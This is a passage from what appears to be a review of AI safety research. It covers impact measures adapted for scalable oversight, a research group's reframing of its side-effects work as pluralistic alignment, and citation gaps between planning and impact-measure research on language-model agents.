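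Work on impact measures has also continued, with a different aim. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to supervising AI systems that people can't easily check. The adapted method appears to require judgments about which outcomes are undesirable, which brings it closer to the planning work than the original measure was.

The Toronto group has adopted the language of alignment more than the other groups have. Its 2024 paper presents consideration for others as a route to "pluralistic alignment", meaning AI that respects the values of people who disagree with each other. The technical content still comes largely from the group's earlier work on side effects, so it is mostly the intended audience that has changed.

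Planning researchers have also begun to study language-model agents, in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. Both lines of research could use this setting. The paper cites no work on impact measures, but it also omits the blame-assignment research, which is closer to its subject. The lack of impact-measure citations may therefore reflect a short reference list more than a division between the fields.
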